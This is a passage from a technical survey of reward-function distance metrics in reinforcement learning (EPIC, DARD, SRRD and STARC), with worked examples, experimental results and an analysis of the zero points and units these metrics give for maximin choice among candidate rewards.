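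They measured each reward's distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, built from rollouts of a random policy, an expert, and a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each reward in the original maze and in a test maze with the wall in a different place. A policy from the original maze runs into the wall in the test maze. The returns below are calculated with the true reward, and values closer to zero are better.

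| Reward | Distance (random) | Distance (expert) | Distance (mixture) | Return, original maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
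| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

In both mazes, distance from the true reward separates the good learned rewards from the bad ones. But the evidence is limited, because there are only four learned rewards and they fall into two clusters. The distances also order the rewards within the better cluster incorrectly. The preference reward is further from the true reward than the regression reward is, yet training on it led to a higher return in the test maze than training on either the regression reward or the true reward.

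AIRL trains a policy alongside each reward it learns, and these policies did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05. Watching them would have suggested the rewards were fine. New policies trained on the same rewards failed, as the EPIC distances predicted.

Mirage matches the true reward except near one spot far from the goal, where it gives more reward than the goal does. The random policy rarely goes there and the expert almost never does, so under either of their coverage distributions Mirage looks closer to the true reward than any learned reward does. The fault shows up only under the mixture of the two policies. Coverage that is too narrow can also make a good reward look bad. When Gleave and colleagues confined the random policy to a small square away from the goal, the regression reward's distance rose to 0.705, about the same as an unrelated reward's.

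Skalse and colleagues later tested EPIC on a much larger sample of 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments and found a correlation of 0.778 between EPIC distance and regret.

### How researchers have used EPIC since

Most later work uses EPIC to score learned rewards. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) reports EPIC distances of 0.47 to 0.54 between its rewards and hand-engineered ones on four simulated robot tasks. One of its baselines, ORIL, had distances of 0.69 to 0.71 on the same tasks, which means ORIL's rewards were almost uncorrelated with the hand-engineered ones.

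*Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel, 2022) used EPIC to choose between behaviours. The agent first learns a range of skills, each with its own reward, and then picks the skill whose reward is closest to that of a new task. In a simulated reaching task, the chosen skill scored 95.9 before any further training, against 87.8 for a similar search that tried skills out in the environment. In a pushing task, the scores were 80.2 and 75.4. Choosing a skill this way requires no trials in the environment, but it does require access to the new task's reward function.

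*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports less encouraging results for systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a policy on it and revises the reward based on the result. On ten simulated manipulation tasks, the best rewards were at a distance of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's own reward, while random rewards were at 0.65. But among the rewards the systems produced, distance did not predict the benchmark score. The rank correlation was −0.08 on those tasks and +0.08 on four other control tasks.

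Part of the reason may be that EPIC ignores shaping by design. Each policy in that study had a fixed training budget, and shaping can determine whether an agent learns a task within it. The coverage distribution also came from competent policies, and in the maze, Mirage was hardest to detect under expert coverage.

### The zero point for maximin

Gleave and colleagues did not design EPIC for worst-case choice, but its normalised reward supplies the zero and the unit that maximin lacks. A designer could replace each candidate R with C(R)/‖C(R)‖ and then apply maximin. Shaping or rescaling a candidate beforehand would no longer affect the choice. Whether the choice is sensible depends on what the zero and the unit represent.

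To find the zero, add up C(R) along a path s0, s1, s2, …, with the usual discounting. The shaping terms γg(s′) − g(s) telescope to −g(s0). The constant −γE[g(S)] applies at every step, so it adds up to −γE[g(S)]/(1 − γ). Averaging over paths gives the return of a policy under the canonical reward:

J_C(π) = J(π) − ( E[g(s0)] + γE[g(S)]/(1 − γ) ).

The expression in brackets is the zero point. It is the expected return of an agent that picks its actions at random in an imaginary world where each next state is a fresh draw from the state distribution, whatever the agent does. The first step earns g(s0) on average. Every later step begins in a random state and earns E[g(S)] on average, so with discounting the later steps add up to γE[g(S)]/(1 − γ).

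Suppose there are four states and γ = 0.9. The reward depends only on the current state, and is 8 in one state and 0 in the others, including the starting state. Then g(s) is the reward in s. If all four states have equal coverage, E[g(S)] is 2 and the zero point is 0.9 × 2/0.1 = 18. If the rewarding state has 70% of the coverage, E[g(S)] is 5.6 and the zero point is 50.4. A policy that moves to the rewarding state on its first step and stays there has a return of 72. This is 54 above the zero point with equal coverage and 21.6 above it with the other distribution, although the task is the same.

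This can change what maximin chooses. Call the rewarding state A, and add a second candidate that gives 8 in another state, B, instead. The agent starts in a third state, goes to either A or B, and stays there. With equal coverage, the two candidates are symmetric, so maximin goes to A or B with probability 1/2 each. With 70% of the coverage on A and 10% on each other state, the zero point is 50.4 for the first candidate and 7.2 for the second, and maximin goes to A with probability 0.82. The imaginary agent is usually in A already, so the first candidate's zero point is high. This lowers the scores under that candidate, and maximin compensates by going to A more often. If a designer took the coverage from the logs of a robot that happened to spend most of its time in A, the resulting planner would favour A.

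The zero point can also be higher than any policy's return. In the one-step task from the introduction of maximin, R1 gives 3 for action a and 1 for b, and R2 gives 0 for a and 2 for b. To apply EPIC, we treat the end of the episode as a second state where the agent stays forever and earns nothing. We make both actions equally likely in the canonical form and keep γ = 0.9.

| Coverage of s0 | Zero point for R1, R2 | Unit for R1, R2 | Probability of a |
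|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11, 5.5 | 1.14, 0.84 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.8, 1.9 | 0.63, 0.42 | 0.59 |

With 50% coverage, the zero point for R1 is 11 because the imaginary agent keeps returning to s0 and collecting the reward again. No real policy can earn more than 3, so every policy falls so far short of the zero point under R1 that maximin always plays a. EPIC's answer depends on the coverage, but not on how the two rewards are shaped or scaled, provided that the shaping applies to every transition, including the impossible one from the end back to s0.

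The zero point also depends on the term γE[g(S)], which EPIC's users tend to leave out because a constant does not affect a correlation. Gleave and colleagues drop it when they compute the distance in practice, and Adeniji and colleagues note that one can omit it. Without this term, the zero point in the four-state example is 0 for both coverage distributions.

Computing a correlation also subtracts each canonical reward's mean over the coverage distribution. If that distribution is the occupancy measure of the policy that generated the data, scaled to add up to 1, subtracting the mean gives that policy a return of zero under every candidate. This zero point is close to the training-features offset in inverse reward design. (Ordinary rollout data match the occupancy measure only roughly, because they do not give earlier steps more weight.) All these versions of the canonical reward produce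 the same EPIC distance, so experiments with EPIC provide no evidence about which zero point suits maximin.

### The unit for maximin

The unit is the standard deviation of the canonical reward over the coverage distribution. In the four-state example, the canonical reward is 0.9 × (R(s′) − E[g(S)]). Its standard deviation is 3.12 with equal coverage and 3.30 when the rewarding state has 70% of the coverage. The constant term does not affect the unit, which is the same for every shaped version of a reward.

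However, the unit measures how much the reward varies from one transition to another, which may have little to do with how much a policy can gain or lose. Suppose a delivery robot's reward also includes a large bonus for sunny weather, which the robot cannot influence. The bonus adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the new reward is equivalent to the old one. But the canonical reward now varies with the weather, so its standard deviation can be much larger. Dividing by this larger unit shrinks the differences between good and bad deliveries and changes the candidate's influence on the worst case.

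## DARD and SRRD: using only transitions that can occur

EPIC's canonical form uses transitions that no agent could make, which is a problem when the rewards being compared are neural networks trained on real data.

### Why EPIC evaluates impossible transitions

To cancel shaping, EPIC averages rewards over next states drawn from one fixed distribution, whatever state the agent is leaving. In practice that distribution is the mix of states in a dataset, and two states paired at random are rarely one step apart. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* gives the example of a ten-by-ten grid where an agent moves one square at a time. Fewer than 400 of the 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state are possible transitions.

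In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward function assigns a value to that jump, but its training data doesn't constrain the value. EPIC's averages consist mostly of values for such impossible transitions, so subtracting them can add more error than the shaping it removes. The problem hardly arises for a hand-written reward, because its formula is usually as meaningful for a jump across the room as for a step.

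### The DARD transformation

Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the environment, which can be a simulator or a network trained to predict the next state. The transformed reward is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ].

A is a random action, and S′ and S″ are successors of s and s′, respectively, sampled from the model. DARD then takes the Pearson distance between two transformed rewards, as EPIC does.

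| Term | Transitions it uses | What shaping with Φ adds |
|---|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | The transition itself | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γE[R(s′, A, S″)] | Random actions taken in s′ | γ²E[Φ(S″)] − γΦ(s′) |
| −E[R(s, A, S′)] | Random actions taken in s | Φ(s) − γE[Φ(S′)] |
| −γE[R(S′, A, S″)] | Steps from a successor of s to a successor of s′ | γE[Φ(S′)] − γ²E[Φ(S″)] |

The terms that shaping adds cancel out in the transformation, so all shaped versions of a reward have the same transformed version. This holds even if the model of the environment is wrong.

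Only the last term still uses transitions that may be impossible. If a robot at a junction turns left, S″ is somewhere along the left corridor, but S′ may be the entrance to the right one, and the robot cannot step from one to the other. Drawing S″ from the true successors of S′ would fix this, but then γ²E[Φ(S″)] would no longer cancel. Wulfe and colleagues accept the error because the two states are at least close together, and a learned reward is more likely to be sensible for a short jump than for a long one.

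Unlike EPIC, DARD depends on the environment's dynamics, because it uses only transitions that can occur. If the dynamics change between the comparison and deployment, the distance may no longer be relevant.

### Navigation and robot-arm tests

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls, an agent must reach a goal while avoiding randomly moving balls. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. For each reward, they measured its distance from the true reward, trained a policy on it, and scored the policy with the true reward, averaging over five runs.

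One of the rewards, included as a check on EPIC, equals the shaped true reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. The researchers also fitted one network to the shaped reward by regression on real transitions and a second on shuffled transitions like those EPIC uses, and learned a third reward from preferences between trajectories. The distances below use data from a random policy.

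| Reward | DARD, Balls | EPIC, Balls | Return, Balls | DARD, Reacher | EPIC, Reacher | Return, Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression, shuffled data | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regression, real data | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
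| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC gives the regression reward a distance of 0.690, about the same as an unrelated reward, although the policy trained on it performs as well as any other. Training the same kind of network on shuffled data reduces the EPIC distance to 0.014, so the impossible transitions must be causing the large distance. In Reacher, EPIC ranks the preference reward above the regression reward, even though the policy trained on the preference reward earns less than half as much. DARD ranks the rewards correctly in both simulations.

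The evidence for that conclusion is fairly limited. Each simulation has only two rewards learned in a realistic way, and in Reacher the good one has a DARD distance of 0.050 and the bad one 0.064, a gap too small to serve as a warning without the returns. The researchers also included squared distances between successive positions in the inputs to the Bouncing Balls networks because these make impossible transitions especially troublesome. In the random environments of Skalse and colleagues, where no reward was learned, DARD's correlation with regret was hardly higher than EPIC's (0.782 against 0.778), although the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls DARD "more predictive and accurate".

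Wulfe and colleagues also generated 128 random rewards for Reacher by varying the weights on distance, effort and reaching the goal. Rewards with a small DARD distance generally produced good policies. Most of the effect came from the sign of the weight on reaching the goal, since policies trained with a negative weight learn to avoid the goal.

Replacing the simulator with a learned model changed the distances little, except in Reacher with expert data. There the arm is usually near the edge of the target zone, and the learned model overestimated how far it would move, which lowered the preference reward's distance from 0.251 to 0.210. A learned model could cause a worse error in driving. If it never predicts collisions and the dataset contains none, DARD may treat two rewards as equivalent when they differ only in how they score a crash.

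DARD failed on the maze that Gleave and colleagues used for EPIC. It gave a regression reward a distance of 0.195 with data from a random policy and 0.480 with data from an expert. EPIC gave 0.015 and 0.034. Making each time step five times longer reduced the DARD distances to 0.016 and 0.048. Wulfe and colleagues explain that an agent moves so little in a short step that all its options have nearly the same reward, so DARD compares noise.

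Their explanation can be made exact for a reward r(s) that depends only on the current state. The transformed reward is then

C(R)(s, a, s′) = γ( r(s′) − E[r(S′)] ).

DARD keeps only the difference between the next state's reward and the average reward of the alternatives available at that moment, so any reward common to all the alternatives cancels out.

### The objections to DARD

Skalse and colleagues criticise DARD in an appendix to the paper that introduces their own metrics, mainly because the transformed reward is not a shaped version of the original. The terms for leaving s and s′ are a form of shaping, with the average reward for a random action as the potential. The remaining term is a constant in EPIC, but in DARD it is −γE[R(S′, A, S″)], which depends on s and s′ together, and no potential can produce such a term in general.

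Applying the transformation twice may therefore give a different reward from applying it once, whereas a canonical form should not change when transformed again. Two rewards that are not equivalent might also have the same transformed version. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a bound on regret, and Skalse and colleagues worry that two rewards could be close under DARD and still lead to unlimited regret. They also say it is unclear whether a reward and its transformed version rank policies in the same order.

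Impossible transitions can still affect the DARD distance. Skalse and colleagues prove this with three states that follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two rewards are zero on every possible transition but differ on the impossible ones. All policies are equally good under both rewards, yet the DARD distance between them is positive. The proof uses a coverage distribution that includes impossible transitions, which data from real rollouts would not contain. But where the agent has a choice, the last term includes impossible transitions even if the coverage distribution does not, as the example below shows.

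### DARD can reverse the order of policies

A small example settles the question about order. The agent starts in s0 and chooses between s1 and s2. Every action in s1 leads to s3, and every action in s2 leads to s4. Both s3 and s4 lead to an end state, where the agent stays forever. The reward depends only on the current state and is 10 in s3, 1 in s2 and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 0.9, going through s1 returns 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and going through s2 returns 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

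The table gives the four terms of the DARD transformation for each step, with both actions equally likely in the averages.

| Step | R(s, a, s′) | γE[R(s′, A, S″)] | −E[R(s, A, S′)] | −γE[R(S′, A, S″)] | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 to s1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| s0 to s2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.45 | +0.45 |
| s1 to s3 | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| s2 to s4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
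| s3 to end | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| s4 to end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entry of −0.45 is −0.9 times the average reward in s1 and s2, which is 0.5. Only the first step has a non-zero transformed reward, so the transformed returns are −0.45 through s1 and +0.45 through s2, which reverses the ranking of the two routes. An agent in s1 can only go to s3, so DARD treats the 10 as common to all its options and removes it. But the agent had a choice one step earlier, and the 10 was the reason to choose s1.

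Applying the transformation again gives −4.5 and +4.5. The last term now includes the impossible jump from s2 to s3, whose transformed reward is 9, and the jump from s1 to s4, whose transformed reward is −9. So the second application changes the result, as Skalse and colleagues suspected.

Those jumps also matter the first time. The original reward depends on the current state, so it gives 1 for jumping from s2 to s3. Suppose a learned reward is correct on every possible transition but gives −19 for this jump, which no agent can make. Because of that error, the transformed reward for going from s0 to s1 rises from −0.45 to 8.55, and the right route ranks first again.

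The example also shows that no bound on regret can shrink to zero with the DARD distance when the distance is computed on data from real rollouts. If the reward in s3 changes from 10 to 0, s2 becomes the better route, but every number in the last column of the table stays the same, so the distance between the original reward and the changed one is exactly zero. The policy that is optimal for the changed reward has a regret of 7.2 under the original. If the original reward in s3 had been 1,000, the regret would be 809.1 and the distance would still be zero.

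DARD can still be useful for comparing learned rewards, since it recognises shaped versions of the same reward and did well in two simulations. A large distance means two rewards are not shaped or rescaled versions of each other, though they may differ only on impossible transitions. A small distance is weaker evidence, especially if the consequences of a choice arrive several steps later.

Optimising the reward after DARD transforms it can change which route maximin chooses. For maximin, a canonical form has to subtract the same zero point from every policy's return, but DARD subtracts 8.55 from the return through s1 and 0.45 from the return through s2. Suppose a second candidate reward gives 5 in s3 and 2 in s2, so its true returns are 4.05 through s1 and 1.8 through s2. Both candidates give a higher original return through s1, so maximin on the original returns chooses s1. After the transformation,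 both give a higher return through s2, so maximin chooses s2. Dividing by a unit afterwards can't fix this, because it never changes which route has the higher return under a candidate.

### SRRD and missing data

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, by Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, proposes the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD). The paper assumes that the researcher has only a sample of transitions with their rewards and cannot evaluate the reward on any others. Most of the transitions that EPIC needs are then missing, either because the sample is too small to include them or because they cannot occur.

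Consider an example with eight states, one action, and a reward of 1 per step plus random shaping. When every transition is available, EPIC gives the same canonical value whatever the shaping. The standard deviation of that value is 2.84 when about a third of the transitions are missing and 7.36 when 77% are missing.

SRRD combines DARD's local averages with an average over the whole sample, then adds four terms to cancel the shaping left over:

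C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S1) − R(s, A, S2) − γR(S3, A, S4) + γ²R(S1, A, S5) − γR(S2, A, S6) + γR(S3, A, S6) − γ²R(S4, A, S5) ].

S1 contains the states that can follow s′, and S5 contains the states that can follow those in S1. Similarly, S2 contains the states that can follow s, except those where an episode ends, and S6 contains the states that can follow those in S2. S3 contains every state that a sampled transition starts from, and S4 every state that one leads to. If the potential is written out for each term, every group appears twice with opposite signs, so shaping cancels regardless of which states the groups contain, as long as no reward is missing.

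The last two terms pair states from different parts of the sample, so some of their rewards will be missing. But S2 lies within S3 and S1 lies within S4, so both terms include at least some real transitions.

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper limits on the shaping that survives when data are missing, relative to the size of the canonical reward. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest reward, the limits are M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. SRRD's limit is a third of EPIC's only because of how they define relative size. In the worst case, the limit on the surviving shaping is 2M for all three methods. They divide it by Z times the number of terms still in the formula, which is two for EPIC, three for DARD and six for SRRD. A formula with more terms therefore gets a lower limit without removing more shaping. They acknowledge that the limits may not predict how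 the methods perform in practice.

### Tests of SRRD

The experiments are better evidence. On 20-by-20 versions of a gridworld and Bouncing Balls, Nyanhongo and colleagues took a reward and a shaped version of it, sampled transitions from each with a random policy, and computed the distance between the two, which should be zero. They varied the number of rollouts from 1 to 2,000 and averaged over 200 trials. SRRD's distance approached zero with less data than DARD's, and DARD's generally needed less than EPIC's. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, the samples covered less than 10% of all combinations, and EPIC did little better than comparing the raw rewards.

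EPIC does poorly here partly because of how the researchers estimate averages. They divide by the number of transitions the formula calls for, not the number in the sample, which has the same effect as giving every missing transition a reward of zero. When they averaged only over the sampled transitions, the distances generally became more accurate, and SRRD still did best when coverage was 20% or less.

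Although SRRD does better than the other methods, it can still place equivalent rewards far apart. In a separate test on a 15-by-15 grid, the researchers compared shaped samples of a single learned reward. Even with every possible move in the sample, SRRD gave a distance of about 0.58, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.33 between rewards that should match perfectly. EPIC and DARD gave distances between 0.63 and 0.70.

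Another experiment used the distances to identify agents. The researchers computed rewards from the behaviour of different agents and labelled each new reward by a vote among its nearest neighbours. They tested four kinds of reward in seven domains, including robot manipulation, the video game StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was the most accurate in 23 of the 28 cases. With StarCraft's game score as the reward, it identified 76.5% correctly, against 69.5% for DARD and 67.4% for EPIC. The differences were usually smaller for rewards inferred from behaviour, and the best result in the hospital data was 63.3%.

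All these methods assume that unwanted differences between rewards take the form of shaping, but errors in a learned reward need not resemble shaping. Nyanhongo and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails by adding random noise to the rewards in a 20-by-20 gridworld. Without noise, SRRD did best, followed by DARD, EPIC and the raw comparison. Noise up to the size of the largest shaped reward narrowed the gaps. At five times that size, all four methods performed almost identically, so canonicalisation no longer helped.

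### Is the SRRD reward a shaped version of the original?

To check, group the terms by the state they depend on. The formula becomes

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ1(s′) − Φ2(s) − γE[R(S3, A, S4)],

where, for any state x,

Φ1(x) = E[ R(x, A, S1) + γR(S1, A, S5) − γR(S4, A, S5) ]

Φ2(x) = E[ R(x, A, S2) + γR(S2, A, S6) − γR(S3, A, S6) ],

with S1, S2, S5 and S6 now following x. Unlike DARD, SRRD has no term that mixes s and s′, apart from the original reward. But it is potential shaping only if Φ1 and Φ2 are the same function, up to a constant. Suppose that S2 keeps the states where an episode ends, and let X″ be a state two random steps after x. Then

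Φ1(x) − Φ2(x) = γE[ R(S3, A, X″) − R(S4, A, X″) ].

This is zero if S3 and S4 have the same distribution. Nyanhongo and colleagues assume they do when they prove a regret bound for SRRD. The bound has the same form as EPIC's, with a constant of 32 instead of 16. But the assumption fails in their ten-state example, where the starting state is in S3 but not S4, and two terminal states are in S4 but not S3. Leaving terminal states out of S2 can also make Φ1 and Φ2 differ.

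SRRD can change which policy is best if a learned reward assigns a large enough value W to an impossible transition. Suppose this transition goes from the starting state to some state z, and the agent never returns to the starting state. SRRD then adds a bonus proportional to W in every state from which z can be two steps away.

If a reward depends only on the current state and action, and no state is terminal, the difference between Φ1 and Φ2 is constant. SRRD then preserves the order of policies in a task that never ends. In the example that DARD got wrong, SRRD gives 7.65 through s1 and 0.45 through s2, minus the same constant for both, which keeps the true gap of 7.2.

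For rewards that depend only on the current state, SRRD's zero point can also be read as the return of an agent that takes one real step at random and is then in states drawn from S4 at every later step. In the example, the first two rewards contribute 0.45. If the five states in S4 have equal weight, their average reward is 2.2, and all later steps contribute 0.81 × 2.2/0.1 = 17.82. The zero point is therefore 18.27, which is more than twice the best return any policy can achieve, and it changes with the sample, as EPIC's does.

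## STARC: canonical forms with regret guarantees

EPIC, DARD and SRRD all try to remove potential shaping, but none removes next-state redistribution, which also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances*, Jenner, Skalse and Gleave (2022) called EPIC and DARD ad hoc, partly because they cover only some of the relevant changes to a reward, and proposed a general class of distances that includes EPIC as a special case. A year later, Skalse and colleagues introduced STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances that removes both potential shaping and next-state redistribution. They proved that a STARC distance is small exactly when optimising one reward in place of the other can do little harm.

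### The three parts of a STARC metric

A STARC metric compares two rewards in a given environment, and a designer builds one by choosing three functions. The first is a canonicalisation function c, which maps each reward R to its canonical form c(R). It has to meet three conditions:

- c is linear, so c(R1 + R2) = c(R1) + c(R2), and doubling R doubles c(R).
- c(R) differs from R only by shaping and next-state redistribution.
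- Two rewards have the same canonical form if and only if they differ only by shaping and redistribution.

DARD fails the second condition, and EPIC fails the third because redistributing a reward can change its EPIC form.

The second function is a norm n, a measure of size that doubles when the reward doubles and is zero only for a reward that is zero everywhere. Dividing by it removes the scale:

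s(R) = c(R) / n(c(R)).

If c(R) is zero everywhere, s(R) is zero too. The third function is a metric m, which measures the distance between the results:

d(R1, R2) = m(s(R1), s(R2)).

The metric can be the norm of the difference, or any metric within constant factors of a norm, such as the angle between the two rewards. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

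The sunny-weather bonus that inflated the delivery robot's unit under EPIC does not do so under STARC. Every policy collects the same bonus on average, so the bonus alone is equivalent to a reward of zero, and its canonical form is zero. Because canonicalization is linear, adding the bonus to another reward leaves that reward's canonical form unchanged.

### Value-adjusted levelling

Skalse and colleagues give a simple canonicalisation function called value-adjusted levelling (VAL). Choose a reference policy π0, and let V(s) be its expected return from state s onwards under the reward R. Then

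c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ],

where S′ is a next state drawn from the environment's dynamics. The first and last terms together give the expected return of taking action a now and following π0 afterwards. Subtracting V(s) leaves the gain from taking a for one step instead of following π0 throughout.

The formula averages over next states, so redistribution cannot affect the result. Neither can shaping. Shaping with a potential Φ adds γΦ(S′) − Φ(s) to the reward and, by the telescoping sum, lowers V(s) by Φ(s). The term −V(s) therefore rises by Φ(s) and γV(S′) falls by γΦ(S′), which cancels the added terms.

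VAL is itself potential shaping with V as the potential, followed by averaging over next states. The shaping theorem then gives the return of any policy π under the canonical reward:

J_C(π) = J(π) − E[V(s0)] = J(π) − J(π0).

The zero point is the return of the reference policy in the real environment. The task whose routes DARD misordered illustrates this, again with γ = 0.9 and a π0 that picks actions at random.

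| Step | R | −V(s) | γV(s′) | Canonical reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 to s1 | 0 | −4.5 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| s0 to s2 | 0 | −4.5 | 0.9 | −3.6 |
| s1 to s3 | 0 | −9 | 9 | 0 |
| s2 to s4 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| s3 to end | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| s4 to end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The random policy's return is 4.5, so VAL changes the routes' returns from 8.1 and 0.9 to 3.6 and −3.6, preserving their order and the gap between them.

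EPIC's canonical form follows from the same formula with two changes. It doesn't average over next states, and it computes V for a random policy in a hypothetical environment where each next state is drawn independently of the current state and action. EPIC's zero point can therefore be higher than any achievable return. VAL's zero point is the return of a policy π0 in the actual environment, so it always lies between the lowest and highest achievable returns. VAL does not depend on a coverage distribution, but the designer has to choose π0 and use it for every reward. Skalse and colleagues used the random policy in their experiments because its value is easy to estimate and it explores.

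The subtraction is the same for all policies only if they start from the same distribution of states. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves more generally that, in tasks that never end, shaping preserves the order of all trajectory distributions if and only if they share a start-state distribution.

Skalse and colleagues remark that V could be computed in a different environment, perhaps one that makes the calculation easier. This works for shaping but not for redistribution. In the earlier example, two next states are equally likely, and one reward function gives 10 and 0 for them while an equivalent one gives 5 and 5. Suppose no rewards follow, and V comes from an environment where the action always leads to the first state. Then V is 10 under the first reward function and 5 under the second, so the canonical values are −5 and 0. V therefore has to come from an environment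 with the real dynamics.

Computing V does not require an exact description of those dynamics, because a neural network can learn V from samples of the reference policy's behaviour. If the reward will be used in a new environment, the samples should come from that environment.

### The smallest equivalent reward

Another canonicalisation function picks the reward with the smallest L2 norm among those that differ only by shaping and redistribution. A reward can be written as a vector with one entry for each combination of state, action and next state, and its L2 norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The changes that shaping and redistribution can make form a linear subspace of these vectors. Any reward splits uniquely into a part inside this subspace and a part at right angles to it, and the minimal L2 form keeps only the second part. By Pythagoras' theorem, adding any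 nonzero vector from the subspace to this part would increase the norm.

In the two-route task, VAL puts the whole difference between the routes on the first step. The minimal form spreads it over the three steps, with rewards of 2.08, 0.94 and 0.84 through s1 and their negatives through s2. With discounting, these add up to 3.6 and −3.6, so both forms give the random policy an expected return of zero.

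That agreement does not hold in general. Suppose the agent in s0 can go to s1, which leads to the end state, or go straight to the end state, where it stays forever. Every state has two actions, γ is 0.9, and the only reward is 1 for choosing s1. No policy can return more than 1, but the minimal form subtracts 1.80 from every return. It makes the vector short partly by giving a small negative reward of −0.16 in the end state, which the agent receives on every later step. The zero point of the minimal form can therefore lie above the best achievable return, as EPIC's can.

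Skalse and colleagues recommend the minimal form for theory. For experiments they recommend VAL, because the minimal form is hard to compute in large environments. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the minimal form to define a standard STARC metric, which is half the L2 distance between minimal forms scaled to length 1. The metric lies between 0 and 1.

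### The range of returns as a unit

Any norm can supply the unit, but one choice has a direct meaning for policies:

n(R) = max J(π) − min J(π),

the difference between the best and worst achievable returns. Dividing by it makes this difference exactly 1 for every reward. It is not a norm on all rewards, because a weather bonus that no policy can influence has a range of zero without being zero itself. On canonical forms it is a norm, since the only canonical form with a range of zero is the zero reward.

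This unit depends only on what the agent can influence, unlike a standard deviation. Computing it requires solving two planning problems for each reward, one to find the best policy and one to find the worst.

### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues measure regret as a share of this range. They call a distance sound if there is a constant U such that, for any two rewards and any policies with J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1),

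J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ U · (max J1 − min J1) · d(R1, R2).

Suppose someone switches from π1 to π2 because R2 ranks π2 at least as high. If the metric is sound and the distance between R1 and R2 is small, the switch can lose only a small share of the range of returns under R1. The bound covers every pair of policies, including those that are optimal under neither reward, so it also applies to maximin policies.

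A distance is complete if the reverse also holds. There must be a constant L > 0 such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies satisfies J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1) and

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≥ L · (max J1 − min J1) · d(R1, R2).

A large distance then means that a large loss is possible. The definition also requires the distance between two rewards to be zero if each reward gives all policies equal value. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is both sound and complete when there are finitely many states and actions.

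The proof of soundness is short when the unit is the range of returns and the metric d is the largest difference, over all policies, between the returns under the two normalised rewards. Switching from π1 to π2 cannot lower the return under the normalised R2. Each policy's return under the normalised R1 is within d of its return under the normalised R2, so the switch loses at most 2d under the normalised R1. Multiplying by the range undoes the normalisation and gives U = 2. A distance of 0.05 therefore guarantees that the switch loses no more than 10% of the range. For other norms, the proof uses the fact that any two norms on a finite-dimensional space agree up to constant factors.

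It follows that any two sound and complete distances also agree up to constant factors. If d1 and d2 both have these properties in an environment, there are positive constants k and K such that

k · d2(R1, R2) ≤ d1(R1, R2) ≤ K · d2(R1, R2)

for all pairs of rewards. Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have essentially answered the question of how to measure the difference between rewards. But the constants depend on the environment and can be large, so a distance of 0.1 might guarantee a small loss under one metric and nothing useful under another. For worst-case choice the agreement settles even less, since canonical forms whose distances agree up to constants can still lead maximin to different policies.

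### The geometry of regret

The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope. Only the part of a reward that points along directions within this polytope can affect the ranking of policies. Projecting the reward onto those directions isolates that part and gives the minimal L2 form.

The angle between two projected rewards measures how much they disagree. At 0° they rank all policies in the same order, and at 180° in opposite orders. Every STARC metric is within constant factors of this angle.

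The same picture explains completeness. The polytope contains a small ball of some diameter ε. If the angle θ between the projected rewards is at most 90°, there are two policies at opposite ends of the ball with equal returns under R2, but whose returns under R1 differ by ε · sin θ times the length of the projected R1. Any angle above zero therefore allows some loss.

Skalse and colleagues also compare their method to normalising a utility function over a finite set of options. Adding a constant to the utilities or multiplying them by a positive number does not change which lotteries over the options a person prefers. We can pick one representative of these equivalent utility functions by giving some fixed option a utility of 0 and scaling the utility vector to length 1. VAL with an L2 unit normalises rewards in much the same way, with the reference policy as the fixed option.

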